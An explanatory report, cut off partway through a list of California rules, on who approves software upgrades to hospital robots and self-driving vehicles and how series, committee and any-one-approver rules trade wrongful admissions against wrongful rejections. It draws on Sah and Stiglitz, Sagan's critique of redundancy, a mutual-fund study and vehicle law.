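# Who approves upgrades to deployed robots and self-driving vehicles, and how approval rules shape what gets through

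## What an upgrade is and who can approve it

Robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines run by artificial intelligence keep changing after they enter service. A carmaker, for example, can change how a car drives overnight by sending it new software through an over-the-air update. Someone must first approve the new version. Sometimes one engineer decides alone. In other cases a company board, a customer and a public authority all have a say, and which versions get through depends partly on whether all of them must agree or only some.

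An upgrade is any change to the software, the learned model or the permitted use of a machine already in service. The developer is the organisation that builds the AI system and produces new versions. The operator runs the machine day to day and may be the same organisation. A release candidate is a version put forward for approval, and an approver is anyone whose consent it needs.

Hospital delivery robots show that such changes have become ordinary. Diligent Robotics (2026), whose Moxi robots carry medicines and lab samples in more than 25 US hospitals, began rolling out a second generation in August 2026. Its chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said the first generation "often had to move conservatively" in busy hallways and that the new one moves more confidently without compromising safety. The company also retrains the robots' model on data from the whole fleet and distributes the retrained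 model in software updates. The company's own announcement gives no figures for how fast the robots drive or how close they come to people, and does not mention who at a hospital has to agree to the next update.

### Four kinds of upgrade

A bug fix corrects a fault and should leave everything else unchanged. *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* (2022), an alert from HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, describes a fix for security flaws in the server that controls Aethon's TUG robots in hospitals. The flaws affected every version before 24, and Aethon itself checked and updated all the sites that used the server.

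A retrained model is harder to reason about. Its inputs and outputs keep the same format but its parameters change, so its behaviour can shift in situations nobody meant to affect. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for admitting new versions of robot skills. They argue that even when a single learned model drives the whole robot, each newly trained version should count as a candidate, to be checked against the old one before it takes over.

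A new capability lets the machine do something it could not do before, such as opening a door. The capability often needs wider permissions, and existing safety rules may not cover it.

The fourth kind of upgrade widens the system's operational design domain (the places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which it is intended) without changing the software. A hospital that lets its robots out of the service corridors and into the public lobby makes this kind of upgrade, possibly without telling the developer. Standards bodies now write rules to address this risk. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that a new American standard for industrial robots has a part for users, because hazards often come from how people use, reconfigure or maintain a robot over time.

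An upgrade's label is a poor guide to what kind of upgrade it is. Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), whose work Qin and colleagues cite, found that about a third of software library releases introduced breaking changes despite their version labels. An operator who approves bug fixes without review and reviews only new capabilities is relying on the developer to label upgrades correctly.

### Why a robot is harder to upgrade than a website

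Companies that run websites typically limit the damage from a bad release by sending a small share of visitors to the new version, watching the error rate, and sending everyone back to the old version if it climbs. Qin and colleagues explain that this works poorly for robots because two versions cannot drive one set of motors at the same time. A fleet owner can try the new version on one robot in thirty, but the new version then fully controls that robot around people.

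The usual health statistics can also mislead. Qin and colleagues imagine a gripper whose new version squeezes 40% harder and skips a check that the object is aligned. It works faster and succeeds more often, and every grip stays below the hard force limit, so data from a monitor that tracks only speed and errors would support releasing it. But the rate of anomalies rises from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for returning to the old version relied on the skipped check.

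Rolling back an upgrade does not undo what has happened, either. A companion paper, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), compares robots with ordinary software, where a blocked message leaves no physical trace, whereas a dropped object or a collision does.

In the 2026 forum thread *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, robot developers blame hard-to-trace faults on fleets with mixed versions, where new software runs with old firmware (the low-level code on the robot's controllers). One contributor's rule is that the robot "moves versions as one unit or not at all". An approver who approves only part of a release can therefore create an untested combination.

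### Approvers and their powers

Approval consists of several powers that different parties can hold. One party proposes a version. Others may approve it, veto it, delay it, restrict where or how it runs, or order a rollback, which returns the machine to its previous version. Someone must also be accountable for the result.

Dell Technologies' *inVia code upgrade on software and robots*, an undated design guide for a warehouse-robot system, describes a process in which the people who propose a version do not approve it. Engineers at the vendor, inVia Robotics, test their changes in the company's own warehouse and submit a release candidate to the Operations department. Operations validates the full system, then either promotes the candidate to release or demotes it for more work. The customer has a say in when updates are installed, which happens in an agreed weekly window outside picking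 hours, but the guide describes no customer vote on what the version contains.

Control over when an update installs can matter a good deal. Viam's *Manage software versions and rollouts*, the documentation of a robot-software platform, describes maintenance windows that hold an update back, and one machine can follow another's window. If the followed machine's software is too old to report its status, the follower is allowed to update and logs an error. If followers had to wait instead, one outdated machine could hold them all up.

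Possible approvers within the developer include the engineering lead and perhaps an internal safety board, such as those at the robotaxi company Waymo. Outside the developer, they include the hardware maker, the integrator who fits the robot to a particular building, the operator, the site owner, any outside assessor hired to examine the evidence, and the regulator. Safety standards divide duties among some of these parties. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, describes a three-part standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, which covers the manufacturer, the robot as adapted to a particular application and site, and the user. According to ANSI's summary of the third part (2026), users are to manage change in both the robot application and its surroundings. This duty is weaker than a veto, because a user may have to reassess the risks of an update it had no power to refuse.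 R15.08 is also written mainly for workplaces where the people around the robots have been trained, unlike hospital visitors.

"Several operators" can mean several people in one organisation, such as a pharmacy manager, a head of logistics and a safety officer who must all sign, or several organisations, such as hospitals that share one vendor's fleet software. A hospital director can overrule a department, but no hospital can overrule another, so a vendor whose customers disagree must either support two versions or make everyone wait. Qin and colleagues say their model leaves out multi-operator authority and organisational policy, among other things, and they expect both to shape real decisions significantly.

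### A hospital robot as an example

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a new navigation model for its delivery robots. The present model drives at 1.0 metre per second and keeps 80 centimetres away from people, while the new one drives at 1.3 metres per second and keeps 50 centimetres away. These numbers are invented, but both speeds are below the 2.0 metres per second rated speed of the delivery robot in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, a 2026 hospital study. A 200-metre run from the pharmacy to a ward would take about 154 seconds instead of 200, but a robot that hit someone would carry about 70% more kinetic energy, since energy grows with the square of speed.

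| Party | Role in the example | Powers it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering lead | Heads the vendor's navigation team | Propose or withdraw the version |
| Internal safety board | Reviews the vendor's test evidence | Approve or veto before any hospital sees it |
| Hardware maker | Supplies the wheeled base and brakes | Veto speeds the brakes cannot handle |
| Integrator | Connected the robots to lifts and doors | Delay until it has repeated its tests |
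| Operator | The hospital's logistics department | Approve, delay, roll back |
| Site owner | Hospital management, or a landlord | Restrict speeds and routes |
| Outside assessor | An engineer the hospital hires | Advise; veto only if a contract or law makes the opinion binding |
| Regulator | A building or fire authority | Veto or restrict within its remit |

Other divisions are possible. The vendor might keep nearly everything for itself, or the contract might require the hospital's signature on every version.

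Real hospitals already hold some of these powers. Mayo Clinic (2024) describes a steering group formed in 2021 and made up of departments that use robots, administrators, technology staff, and risk and safety staff. Its tasks include reviewing changes and endorsing recommendations. The clinic also sets travel speeds and no-go zones for the robots on its campus. A campus limit of 1.0 metre per second would cancel most of the new model's advantage without anyone vetoing it, but the robots would still pass closer to people, which is the change a patient on crutches would notice.

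Outside authorities review only some aspects of a deployed robot. Timmins (2023), in *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals*, explains the position of California's hospital-building regulator on automatic guided vehicles. The hospital must submit a plan for approval, including how the vehicles behave during a fire alarm, and the local fire authority must also approve the fire and life-safety matters. The building regulator has no authority to enforce operational and maintenance issues, and Timmins gives no rule for later software updates. The hospital is responsible for the safety of patients, staff and visitors, so it might well have to answer for a passing distance that the vendor chose.

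In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance on AI tools in healthcare. According to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they warned that a tool's performance can drift when vendors roll out updates, and urged hospitals to name who monitors and evaluates such tools. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* adds that hospitals should set up lines of communication with vendors about performance updates. A hospital that follows all of these recommendations may still be told about upgrades without having the power to approve them.

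The table doesn't list nurses and porters, but they can stop an upgrade by not using the robot. The 2024 scoping review *New colleague or gimmick hurdle* describes a study in which hospital staff found the robots so unreliable that they did the tasks themselves and refused to keep using them.

### The path of a release candidate

The vendor starts with offline tests, in simulation or on recorded data. It runs the navigation model through thousands of simulated corridors where people step out of doorways, sensor readings arrive late and lifts are blocked. A candidate that fails goes back to the engineers.

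The next step may be shadow deployment, in which the new model receives live input from a working robot and computes what it would do while the old model keeps control. Engineers then compare the two models' outputs. In simulated trials by Qin and colleagues, shadow running exposed a tendency to retry actions too often, which isolated testing had missed. Shadow deployment cannot show how people would react to the new model's actions, because the robot never carries them out. In a corridor, for example, engineers can count how often the new model would have passed within 50 centimetres of someone, but they cannot tell whether that person would have flinched or stepped into the robot's path.

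Only a staged rollout can show that. The hospital might start with one robot in a service corridor at night, then add a ward, then the rest of the fleet. A contract can require new approval at each step or treat the first approval as covering them all. Mayo Clinic introduces robots in a similar progression, from proof of concept to pilot to phased deployment. Its staff interviewed 63 patients in the cafeteria and lobby while robots worked nearby, but those patients could not approve or reject the deployment.

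After activation, staff or software keep watching for near misses, emergency stops and calls for human help, and somebody needs the authority to act on what they see. The most drastic response is to roll back to the old version. Qin and colleagues also describe sending a version back to testing or shadow status, or confining it to lower-risk settings, which here could mean using the new model only in service corridors. All of these responses assume that the old version still loads and works with the current firmware, so someone has to check that before activation.

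### The two errors

Approvers wrongly admit an upgrade when they let through a harmful version, and wrongly reject one when they refuse a beneficial version. The hospital has made the first error if the new navigation model knocks over a patient whom the old one would have avoided. It has made the second if medicines keep arriving late because it refused the upgrade, when people would have adjusted easily to the robot passing closer to them. Refusing a security fix can be more dangerous than approving it, and a long delay does the same harm as a refusal for as long as it lasts. Whether an upgrade is harmful also depends on where the robot is used, since the same version may be an improvement in a basement corridor and a hazard on a children's ward.

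The rate of the first error is the share of proposed harmful versions that are admitted, and the rate of the second is the share of proposed beneficial versions that are refused. With the same evidence, a stricter threshold generally lowers the first rate and raises the second. The two rates are easy to confuse. Qin and colleagues define a "false accept rate" as the share of faulty versions activated, but the zero they report under that name for a screening test is the share of good versions refused. The test passed six of 24 faulty versions.

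Suppose developers propose 100 versions, 80 beneficial and 20 harmful. Hospital A approves 64 of the beneficial versions and 4 of the harmful ones, while Hospital B approves 20 beneficial versions and 1 harmful one. A refuses a fifth of the beneficial versions and B refuses three quarters, but A lets through four times as many harmful ones. An outsider who sees only the versions that went into service might think the two policies are much alike, because about 6% of A's upgrades and 5% of B's were harmful.

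Telling A from B requires a record of every candidate, including the refused ones. The prototype that Qin and colleagues built keeps a similar record, covering where each version came from, its test and shadow results, the activation decision, and what happened afterwards. Testing an approval rule would also require a record of who was asked, how each of them answered and how long they took. For refused versions, it would require some evidence of how they would have performed, perhaps from leaving them in shadow mode or from another hospital that accepted the same version.

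Records of refused upgrades rarely become public. Many refusals happen inside the developer, before any customer or regulator has heard of the version. The engineers then fix the candidate and resubmit it under a new number, as inVia's demotion step allows, so the refusal looks like part of ordinary development. A version that never ran also causes no accident, so it triggers no incident report. And a company has little reason to publish a list of faults it found in its own software, because competitors and claimants' lawyers could use it.

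## How the number and order of approvers changes what is admitted

Companies publish little about the upgrades they refuse, so the clearest account of how approval rules produce the two errors comes from economic theory. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two kinds of organisation. In a hierarchy, a proposal moves up through the levels and each must approve it. In what they called a polyarchy, any unit can accept a proposal on its own. They were comparing central planning with free markets, but the same arithmetic applies to a hospital deciding on robot software. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which accept a proposal once a set number of members approve it.

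### The basic arithmetic

Suppose each approver says yes to a given upgrade with probability $p$, independently of the others. In series, all $n$ approvers must say yes, so the chance of admission is $p^n$. If any one approver can admit the upgrade, it gets in unless all of them refuse, which gives a chance of $1-(1-p)^n$. Under k-of-n approval, the upgrade gets in with exactly $k$ yes votes, or $k+1$, or any number up to $n$, and the chance is the sum of those possibilities:

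$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

Competent approvers have a higher $p$ for beneficial upgrades than for harmful ones. To see how the rules differ, suppose, with invented rates, that developers propose 80 beneficial and 20 harmful upgrades, and every approver passes a beneficial one with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.2.

| Rule | Chance of admission | Beneficial upgrades admitted (of 80) | Harmful upgrades admitted (of 20) |
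|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | $p$ | 72 | 4 |
| Three in series | $p^3$ | 58.3 | 0.2 |
| Two of three | $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$ | 77.8 | 2.1 |
| Any one of three | $1-(1-p)^3$ | 79.9 | 9.8 |

Requiring three approvers in series instead of one blocks nearly all the harmful upgrades, but also about 14 more beneficial ones. A two-of-three panel admits fewer harmful upgrades and more beneficial ones than a single approver, because one mistaken person can't decide the outcome. If any one of three people can approve an upgrade, almost all the beneficial upgrades get in, along with nearly half of the harmful ones.

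Each approver added in series stops fewer harmful upgrades per beneficial upgrade refused than the one before. The second approver refuses 7.2 beneficial upgrades to stop 3.2 harmful ones. The third refuses 6.5 to stop 0.6, and a fourth would refuse 5.8 to stop 0.13. Eight parties might have some say over the hospital robot's new navigation model. If all eight held a veto and made mistakes at these rates, only 34 of the 80 beneficial upgrades would survive. The last five approvers would together refuse 24 beneficial upgrades and stop less than a fifth of one harmful upgrade.

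If the approvers in a series judge independently, their order affects how many upgrades each one reviews but not which upgrades get through. The first approver sees all 100 candidates, the second sees 76 and the third sees about 66, so it makes sense to put cheap automated tests first and expensive hospital trials last. Fewer than one of those 66 is harmful, so more than six of the seven or so upgrades that the third approver refuses are beneficial.

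The series needs about 242 reviews for the 100 candidates, while approvers who take turns until one says yes need only 138. Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members of a committee review every proposal at the same time, which would take 300 reviews here. A two-of-three panel that called in its third member only when the other two disagreed would need about 221, fewer than the series.

### When each rule is best

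The best rule depends on how many candidates are harmful and on what each error costs. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one number:

$$\beta=\frac{\text{share of harmful proposals}\times\text{loss from admitting one}}{\text{share of beneficial proposals}\times\text{gain from admitting one}}$$

The best $k$ maximises the admission rate for beneficial proposals minus $\beta$ times the admission rate for harmful ones. It provably rises with $\beta$, so a worse mix of proposals requires more approvers to agree.

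In the example, requiring unanimity instead of two-of-three approval rejects 19.4 more beneficial upgrades and stops 1.9 more harmful ones. Unanimity is therefore better only if wrongly admitting an upgrade is more than about ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. Letting any one approver admit an upgrade is better than two-of-three only if a wrongful rejection is at least 3.6 times as bad as a wrongful admission, so two-of-three is the best of the three rules between those thresholds.

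The break-even point depends heavily on the share of candidate upgrades that are harmful. If half were harmful, requiring unanimity would be worthwhile once the cost ratio passed 2.5. If 5% were harmful, the ratio would have to exceed 48. So a hospital whose vendor tests its software well has less reason to require every approver to sign off.

So one rule for all upgrades is probably a mistake. A faster navigation model slightly shortens the hospital's wait for medicines but might lead to a patient breaking a hip, so a cost ratio far above ten seems reasonable. For a security fix, the ratio could be one or less. The hospital still needs its own way of sorting upgrades into these groups, since it can't rely on how the upgrades are labeled.

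Adding approvers can work better than requiring unanimity. A panel of five that needs four yes votes admits 73.5 beneficial upgrades and 0.13 harmful ones. Both figures are better than those for three approvers in series, though the panel needs two more reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz show that as a committee grows, the best number of required votes also grows, but by less than the number of members added. With five approvers, unanimity is the best rule only if wrongly admitting an upgrade is more than about 205 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

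In principle, if the required share of yes votes is between 20% and 90%, the chances of approving a bad upgrade and of rejecting a good one both shrink towards zero as the panel grows. If approval must be unanimous, a growing panel eventually rejects everything. Sah (1991) notes that perfect reliability would require infinitely many reviewers, and therefore infinite cost. In practice, reliability reaches a limit much sooner, because panel members tend to make the same mistakes.

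### Approvers who read the same report

The hospital's logistics department, its outside assessor and the hardware maker may all judge the new navigation model by the vendor's test report. If the report leaves out the kind of corridor where the model fails, all three are likely to approve it.

Suppose the reports on 10% of harmful upgrades mislead everyone who reads them. The approvers make their other mistakes independently, and each still passes 20% of harmful upgrades overall. Three approvers in series now admit 2.0 harmful upgrades instead of 0.16, and adding more readers of the same report cannot bring that number below 2. They still refuse about 22 beneficial upgrades. Requiring all three to approve is now better than requiring two of three only if a wrongly admitted upgrade does about 33 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected one, compared with ten times when all mistakes are independent.

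Gathering separate evidence improves decisions more than adding another approver. Two approvers who each run their own tests admit 64.8 beneficial upgrades and 0.8 harmful ones, which is more beneficial and fewer harmful upgrades than three approvers admit when they share the vendor's report. The hospital could get separate evidence by driving the robot through its own lobby. Repeating the same test adds almost nothing. In Qin and colleagues' trials, a screening test let through six of 24 faulty robot skills, and it would presumably pass the same six a second time. Approvers who all use the same AI model to read the test logs have a similar problem.

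A common-mode failure is what engineers call a fault that disables every backup at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. The essay responds to *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), which warned about the rush to post more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan argued that extra guards could make a site less secure, and gave common-mode failure as one of three reasons.

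An extra approver can give an attacker another way in. If each of three approvers independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt or hacked, and any one of them can release software, the chance of a malicious release is about 3%. If two must agree, the chance falls to about 0.03%, which is one reason some update systems require several cryptographic signatures.

### Approvers who rely on each other

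Sagan's second reason is social shirking, in which people take less care when they believe others will do the job. In his numbers, which appear in a reply by Bunn (2004), *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Together, two guards are then 84% effective, three are slightly less effective, and six are useless.

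Bunn found it implausible that adding guards would make a force's total effectiveness collapse, since many facilities around the world employ large guard forces. If each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting from it, the total never collapses, and with a multiplier of 0.95 it rises to nearly 100%. A larger force might also give guards a reason to stay during an attack. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run because they felt hopelessly outgunned. Bunn's main complaint was that there was no public data showing which curve was right.

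Three approvers in series admit more harmful upgrades than one careful approver if relying on each other raises each one's pass rate for harmful upgrades from 20% to more than 58%. That would be a very large loss of care, so shirking alone probably doesn't make three approvers worse than one. It can still remove much of the benefit of adding approvers. If each approver passes 40% of harmful upgrades, the three together admit 6.4% of them, eight times the 0.8% they would admit if they stayed careful. Experiments on second checkers give some idea of how large the effect is in practice.

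NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and none caught the fault. Norman suspects the reviewers of shirking, but he offers no evidence about how carefully they worked, and they might all have relied on the same faulty drawings.

US nuclear sites already held mock attacks, and Bunn proposed using them to measure guards' performance. A developer could similarly slip release candidates with known faults into the review queue and count how many the approvers catch. It would have to keep those candidates off real robots.

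Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks when they feel protected, as drivers may do when they wear seat belts. Engineers who know that three more parties will check their work might submit rougher versions. Suppose this doubles the number of harmful candidates from 20 to 40. Three independent approvers in series would still admit only 0.3 of them. But if the approvers all rely on the same misleading report for one harmful upgrade in ten, they would admit about four, as many as a single approver would admit from a careful developer's 20.

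A computer simulation of Sagan's ideas in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) produced a similar pattern. Common-mode errors made the simulated security system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Overcompensation did no damage by itself but left the system vulnerable to common-mode errors. The simulation used no field data, so it shows that Sagan's mechanisms could work together but not how strong they are. Ghaffarzadegan also mentions Yellman, who thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy.

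Norman adds a fourth problem, which is that dedicated workers get around safety measures that stop them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open locked doors. An engineer with a deadline and eight signatures to collect might decide that a change to the robot's speed settings counts as configuration and needs no approval.

### Unequal expertise

The arithmetic so far treats all approvers as equally skilled. Suppose instead that a hospital has two competent approvers and a third who knows nothing about robots and in effect tosses a coin. Under a two-of-three rule, this panel admits 72 beneficial upgrades and 4 harmful ones, the same as one competent approver would admit alone, so voting no longer has any benefit. If the approvers worked in series, the third would halve the number of both beneficial and harmful upgrades admitted.

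Approvers may also know about different things. The hardware maker understands the brakes, but the pharmacy manager and the head of logistics don't. If the hardware maker passes 5% of upgrades with a braking fault, the other two each pass 80%, and all three decide independently, a two-of-three rule admits 66% of the faulty upgrades because the other two usually outvote the hardware maker. An approver with rare knowledge therefore needs a veto, which in this case would limit the share admitted to at most 5%.

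Not every approver needs a veto. The hospital could require the hardware maker's consent plus that of either of the other two. This rule would let through 4.8% of braking faults, compared with 3.2% if all three had to agree. If each approver passes 90% of beneficial upgrades, the rule admits 71 of the 80, compared with 58 under unanimity.

Christensen and Knudsen (2010), in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, developed a general theory of the mixed structures between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy. They proved how to arrange a given number of fallible people to make the group as reliable as possible, and applied the theory to a bank. A later article on this design approach, *How Decisions Can Be Organized*, covers more practical questions, such as where inexperienced decision makers do the least harm.

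Delegating a decision to an expert can work better than holding a vote. *Organizational Decision Making* compares a single decider, delegation to an expert, majority voting and averaging of opinions, and examines when delegation works best. Delegation requires somebody to recognise which expert a case needs. The right expert might not be obvious for a new navigation model, because a change in how the robot plans its route can also change how hard it brakes.

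### Strategic vetoes

Sah and Stiglitz assume that approvers want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. Even then, an approver may have reason to vote against their own judgement. If one of three approvers in series doubts an upgrade, their refusal changes the outcome only if both of the others approve. In the example, an upgrade that two approvers pass and a third doubts is still 91% likely to be beneficial, so the doubter should sign anyway unless wrongly admitting an upgrade is more than ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If each approver reasons like this about the others, their signatures are weaker evidence that the upgrade is beneficial than they seem.

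Sah and Stiglitz argue that everyone will vote honestly as long as approvers pass at least half of good proposals and at most half of bad ones. But their proof compares honest voting only with voting the opposite way, and leaves out approving everything, which is the tempting option here. That temptation disappears at the same cost ratio at which unanimity becomes the best rule, so approvers with shared aims have a reason to hide their doubts only when the hospital should have chosen a different rule.

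Approvers with different aims are harder to deal with, because they can use a veto to bargain. The hardware maker, for example, might withhold its consent until the vendor buys newer brakes. Suppose one approver refuses a fifth of the upgrades it would otherwise pass, for reasons unrelated to safety. In series, the number of beneficial upgrades admitted falls from 58 to 47. Under two-of-three, it falls only from 78 to 75. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, mentions a rule that invited this kind of veto, IBM's mainframe-era "nonconcur policy", which let any department veto a project started anywhere in the firm.

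A veto leaves the current version running, whether or not it is safe. Rollbacks and emergency stops may therefore need a different rule. If pausing the robots would do little harm compared with an injury, any one party should be able to order a pause, even where approving a new version takes several signatures.

### What delay costs

When approvers work one after another, their review times add up. Sah and Stiglitz point out that when delay is harmful, the loss is greatest in a hierarchy, smallest in a committee whose members review simultaneously, and in between in a polyarchy.

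The longer a safety fix waits for approval, the more people the fault is likely to injure. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day, a fault that injures one person per 100,000 robot-hours would injure someone every ten days on average. If three approvers each needed two weeks to review the fix and worked at the same time, the fault would injure an average of 1.4 people before the fix went out. If each waited for the previous one to finish, the same reviews would take six weeks, and the fault would injure an average of 4.2 people.

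Approvers review the fix because it might itself be harmful. Suppose there is a 5% chance of that and, for simplicity, that nobody refuses a sound fix. One approver would admit a harmful fix 20% of the time, and three in series would admit it 0.8% of the time. The two extra approvers therefore have slightly less than a 1% chance of stopping a harmful fix that one approver would have admitted. The extra four weeks of review lead to about 2.7 injuries on average, so the extra reviews prevent more injuries than they cause only if a harmful fix would injure more than about 280 people before anyone rolled it back. That is hard to imagine if the vendor starts with a few robots.

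Whether extra reviews are worth the delay depends heavily on how dangerous the old version is. If its fault injures only one person a year across the whole fleet, the extra reviews are worth it once a harmful fix would injure about eight people. To decide how long to spend on review, approvers therefore need to know the current version's injury rate as well as the new version's risks.

### A test on mutual funds

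Csaszar ran the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's theory, using US mutual funds. Researchers can rarely see the proposals an organisation rejected, but funds must report their holdings every quarter, and share prices show how the stocks they didn't buy performed.

The sample was 609 stock funds, which made 153,457 purchases over ten quarters from late 2004 to early 2007. Csaszar sorted the funds into three groups using descriptions from the investment research firm Morningstar. In 324 funds, one manager decided alone. In 233, several managers decided together, and in 52, each of several managers could buy independently. Csaszar counted buying a stock as an error if it then returned less than the average of the stocks the fund might have bought, and passing over a stock as an error if it did at least as well as that average. Csaszar then compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000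 random portfolios drawn from the same stocks.

The results went in the direction the theory predicts. Funds whose managers could buy independently bought 26 stocks a quarter on average, against 16 for funds whose managers had to agree. The funds with independent managers missed fewer good stocks but bought more bad ones. The differences in these two errors were about 0.15 to 0.18 points on a standardised scale and remained after Csaszar controlled for fund size, risk and type of investment. But decision structure on its own explained less than 1% of the variation between funds in either error. Funds with a single manager fell in between, but their results did not differ significantly from those of funds that required agreement.

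Csaszar did not assign the structures at random, so something else about the funds may explain part of the difference. This is less likely because managers told Csaszar that they sell stocks semi-automatically, so structure should have little effect on errors in selling, and it made no difference to them.

The sorting is open to question because Csaszar assumed that all managers had to agree whenever a description named several without explaining how they worked together. Morningstar's information may also be unreliable. In *To Group or Not to Group?*, Patel and Sarkissian (2012) found that Morningstar and another major database disagreed about funds' management structure in an average of about 20% of cases a year.

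Csaszar's study did not test two-of-three rules. Fewer than 1% of funds required approval from more than one manager but not all of them, and Csaszar excluded those funds.

The two errors added up to about the same total under all three structures, and that total was no better than random picking would produce. Stock returns are so hard to predict that managers approve good and bad stocks at nearly the same rate, so changing the rule can only trade one error for the other. Approvers of robot software have better information. They can learn a good deal about the software from a test in which a robot runs into a dummy, and with informative tests a two-of-three panel can reduce both errors at once. Even for funds, the finding that structure makes no overall difference may not hold. Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* reports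 a later study in which more egalitarian teams earned higher returns than hierarchical ones. But an egalitarian team can still require everyone's agreement, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

### How machine upgrades differ from the model

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each proposal is reviewed once, but developers usually resubmit a refused release candidate. If a developer may submit each upgrade three times and the approvers judge it afresh each time, three approvers in series eventually admit 78 of the 80 beneficial upgrades and only 0.5 of the harmful ones. That beats every rule in the table, though it can triple the wait. But approvers who see the same evidence again will probably give the same answer, so the effect of resubmitting depends on whether the developer has fixed something or run new tests in the meantime. A lone approver is a bad safeguard when developers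 can keep resubmitting. With three fresh attempts, a harmful upgrade's chance of getting past one approver rises from 20% to 49%, the same as if it had three approvers and needed only one of them to admit it.

Revision between reviews may explain how good proposals get through very long chains of approval. Csaszar cites Procter & Gamble, where new product proposals often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. If 40 reviewers had independently approved or rejected each proposal, and each had approved 90% of the good ones, about one good proposal in 68 would have got through. Presumably most reviewers asked for changes instead of rejecting the proposal.

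Approvers of upgrades can also say more than yes or no. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each person reduces what they know to a single vote because sharing all of it would be impractical. But a hardware maker can explain that the brakes are safe up to 1.1 metres per second, and the hospital can approve the new model with that limit. *Communication In Organizations*, which extends their theory, argues that hierarchies offer better opportunities for such exchanges than polyarchies do, though people have to be willing to use them.

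Upgrades also depend on one another. A hospital that refuses version 12 may later have to jump from version 11 straight to version 13, a step the vendor might never have tested. Refusing one upgrade can therefore make the next one riskier, whereas a fund that passes over a stock this quarter can buy it in the next.

The biggest difference may be that no single owner bears all the consequences. The formula for $\beta$ uses one figure for the harm of a bad upgrade and one for the benefit of a good one, but a vendor and a hospital can honestly disagree about both. The vendor might consider a wrongly admitted upgrade five times as bad as a wrongly rejected one, while the hospital, which has to care for any injured patient and may be sued, might consider it 30 times as bad. With the error rates in the example, the vendor should then prefer two-of-three and the hospital should insist on unanimity.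 A contract or a law has to settle this dispute, because better evidence about the robot wouldn't resolve it.

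## What the law requires before a vehicle's driving software changes

For road vehicles, legislators and regulators have settled part of this dispute by specifying who must approve a change. The legal texts do not show how carefully an authority reads applications or how often it refuses them.

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis on city streets and has trained a new driving model that can also drive on freeways. Releasing it would add freeways to the cars' operational design domain, the conditions they are designed to drive in. It would also replace the current model, which may change how the cars drive on city streets. Several legal systems require permission to expand the domain but leave the decision to replace the model largely to the company.

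| Legal system | Who decides on freeway driving | What triggers the duty to ask | What the company may change alone | Urgent fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The company | Nothing specific to automated driving | Driving software, if required safety equipment keeps working | Company sends them at once and reports safety defects within five working days |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles, plus the Public Utilities Commission for passenger service | Any of seven listed changes | A new model that stays within the permit | Company sends them at once unless they make a listed change |
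| UN rules | A national approval authority | A change that affects what the authority approved | Changes that the maker finds have no such effect | No separate emergency route |
| China | The industry ministry | Any over-the-air update needs a filing, and some need approval | Nothing without a filing | A fix for a safety defect is also a recall |
| Britain (not fully in force) | The Secretary of State for Transport | A use outside the authorised places and circumstances | Depends on regulations still to come | Depends on regulations still to come |

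### US federal law

No federal official approves a driving model before an American company installs it. Under self-certification, the maker declares that each new vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some vehicles afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and electronic stability control, but none sets requirements for how well an automated system drives. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that NHTSA began collecting comments in July 2026 on new guidance covering subjects including safety cases and testing. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

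Under federal law, the company can send the freeway release to its whole fleet on the day its own engineers approve it. But it cannot knowingly disable equipment that federal safety standards require, so a release that switched off stability control would be illegal. A company whose cars have no steering wheel may also need a federal exemption, which can carry conditions.

Federal control begins when something goes wrong. A maker that finds a safety defect, which can be a flaw in driving software, must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also open its own investigation and order a recall. The maker doesn't need the agency's consent to send out a repair, so an urgent fix can reach the cars before the company files the recall papers.

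As a result, a company must do more federal paperwork to repair a dangerous fault in freeway driving than to introduce freeway driving. The company might be tempted to call the repair a routine improvement, but doing so risks civil penalties if NHTSA later concludes that it knew about a defect.

### California

California requires the advance approval that federal law leaves out. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the rules for self-driving vehicles that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026. A company that already holds a deployment permit must get an amended application approved before it makes any of seven changes:

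1. operating at a different level of automation, on a scale from the engineering body SAE International (at level 3 a person must be ready to take over, and at level 4 nobody need be);
2. driving on a type of road that the permit does not cover;
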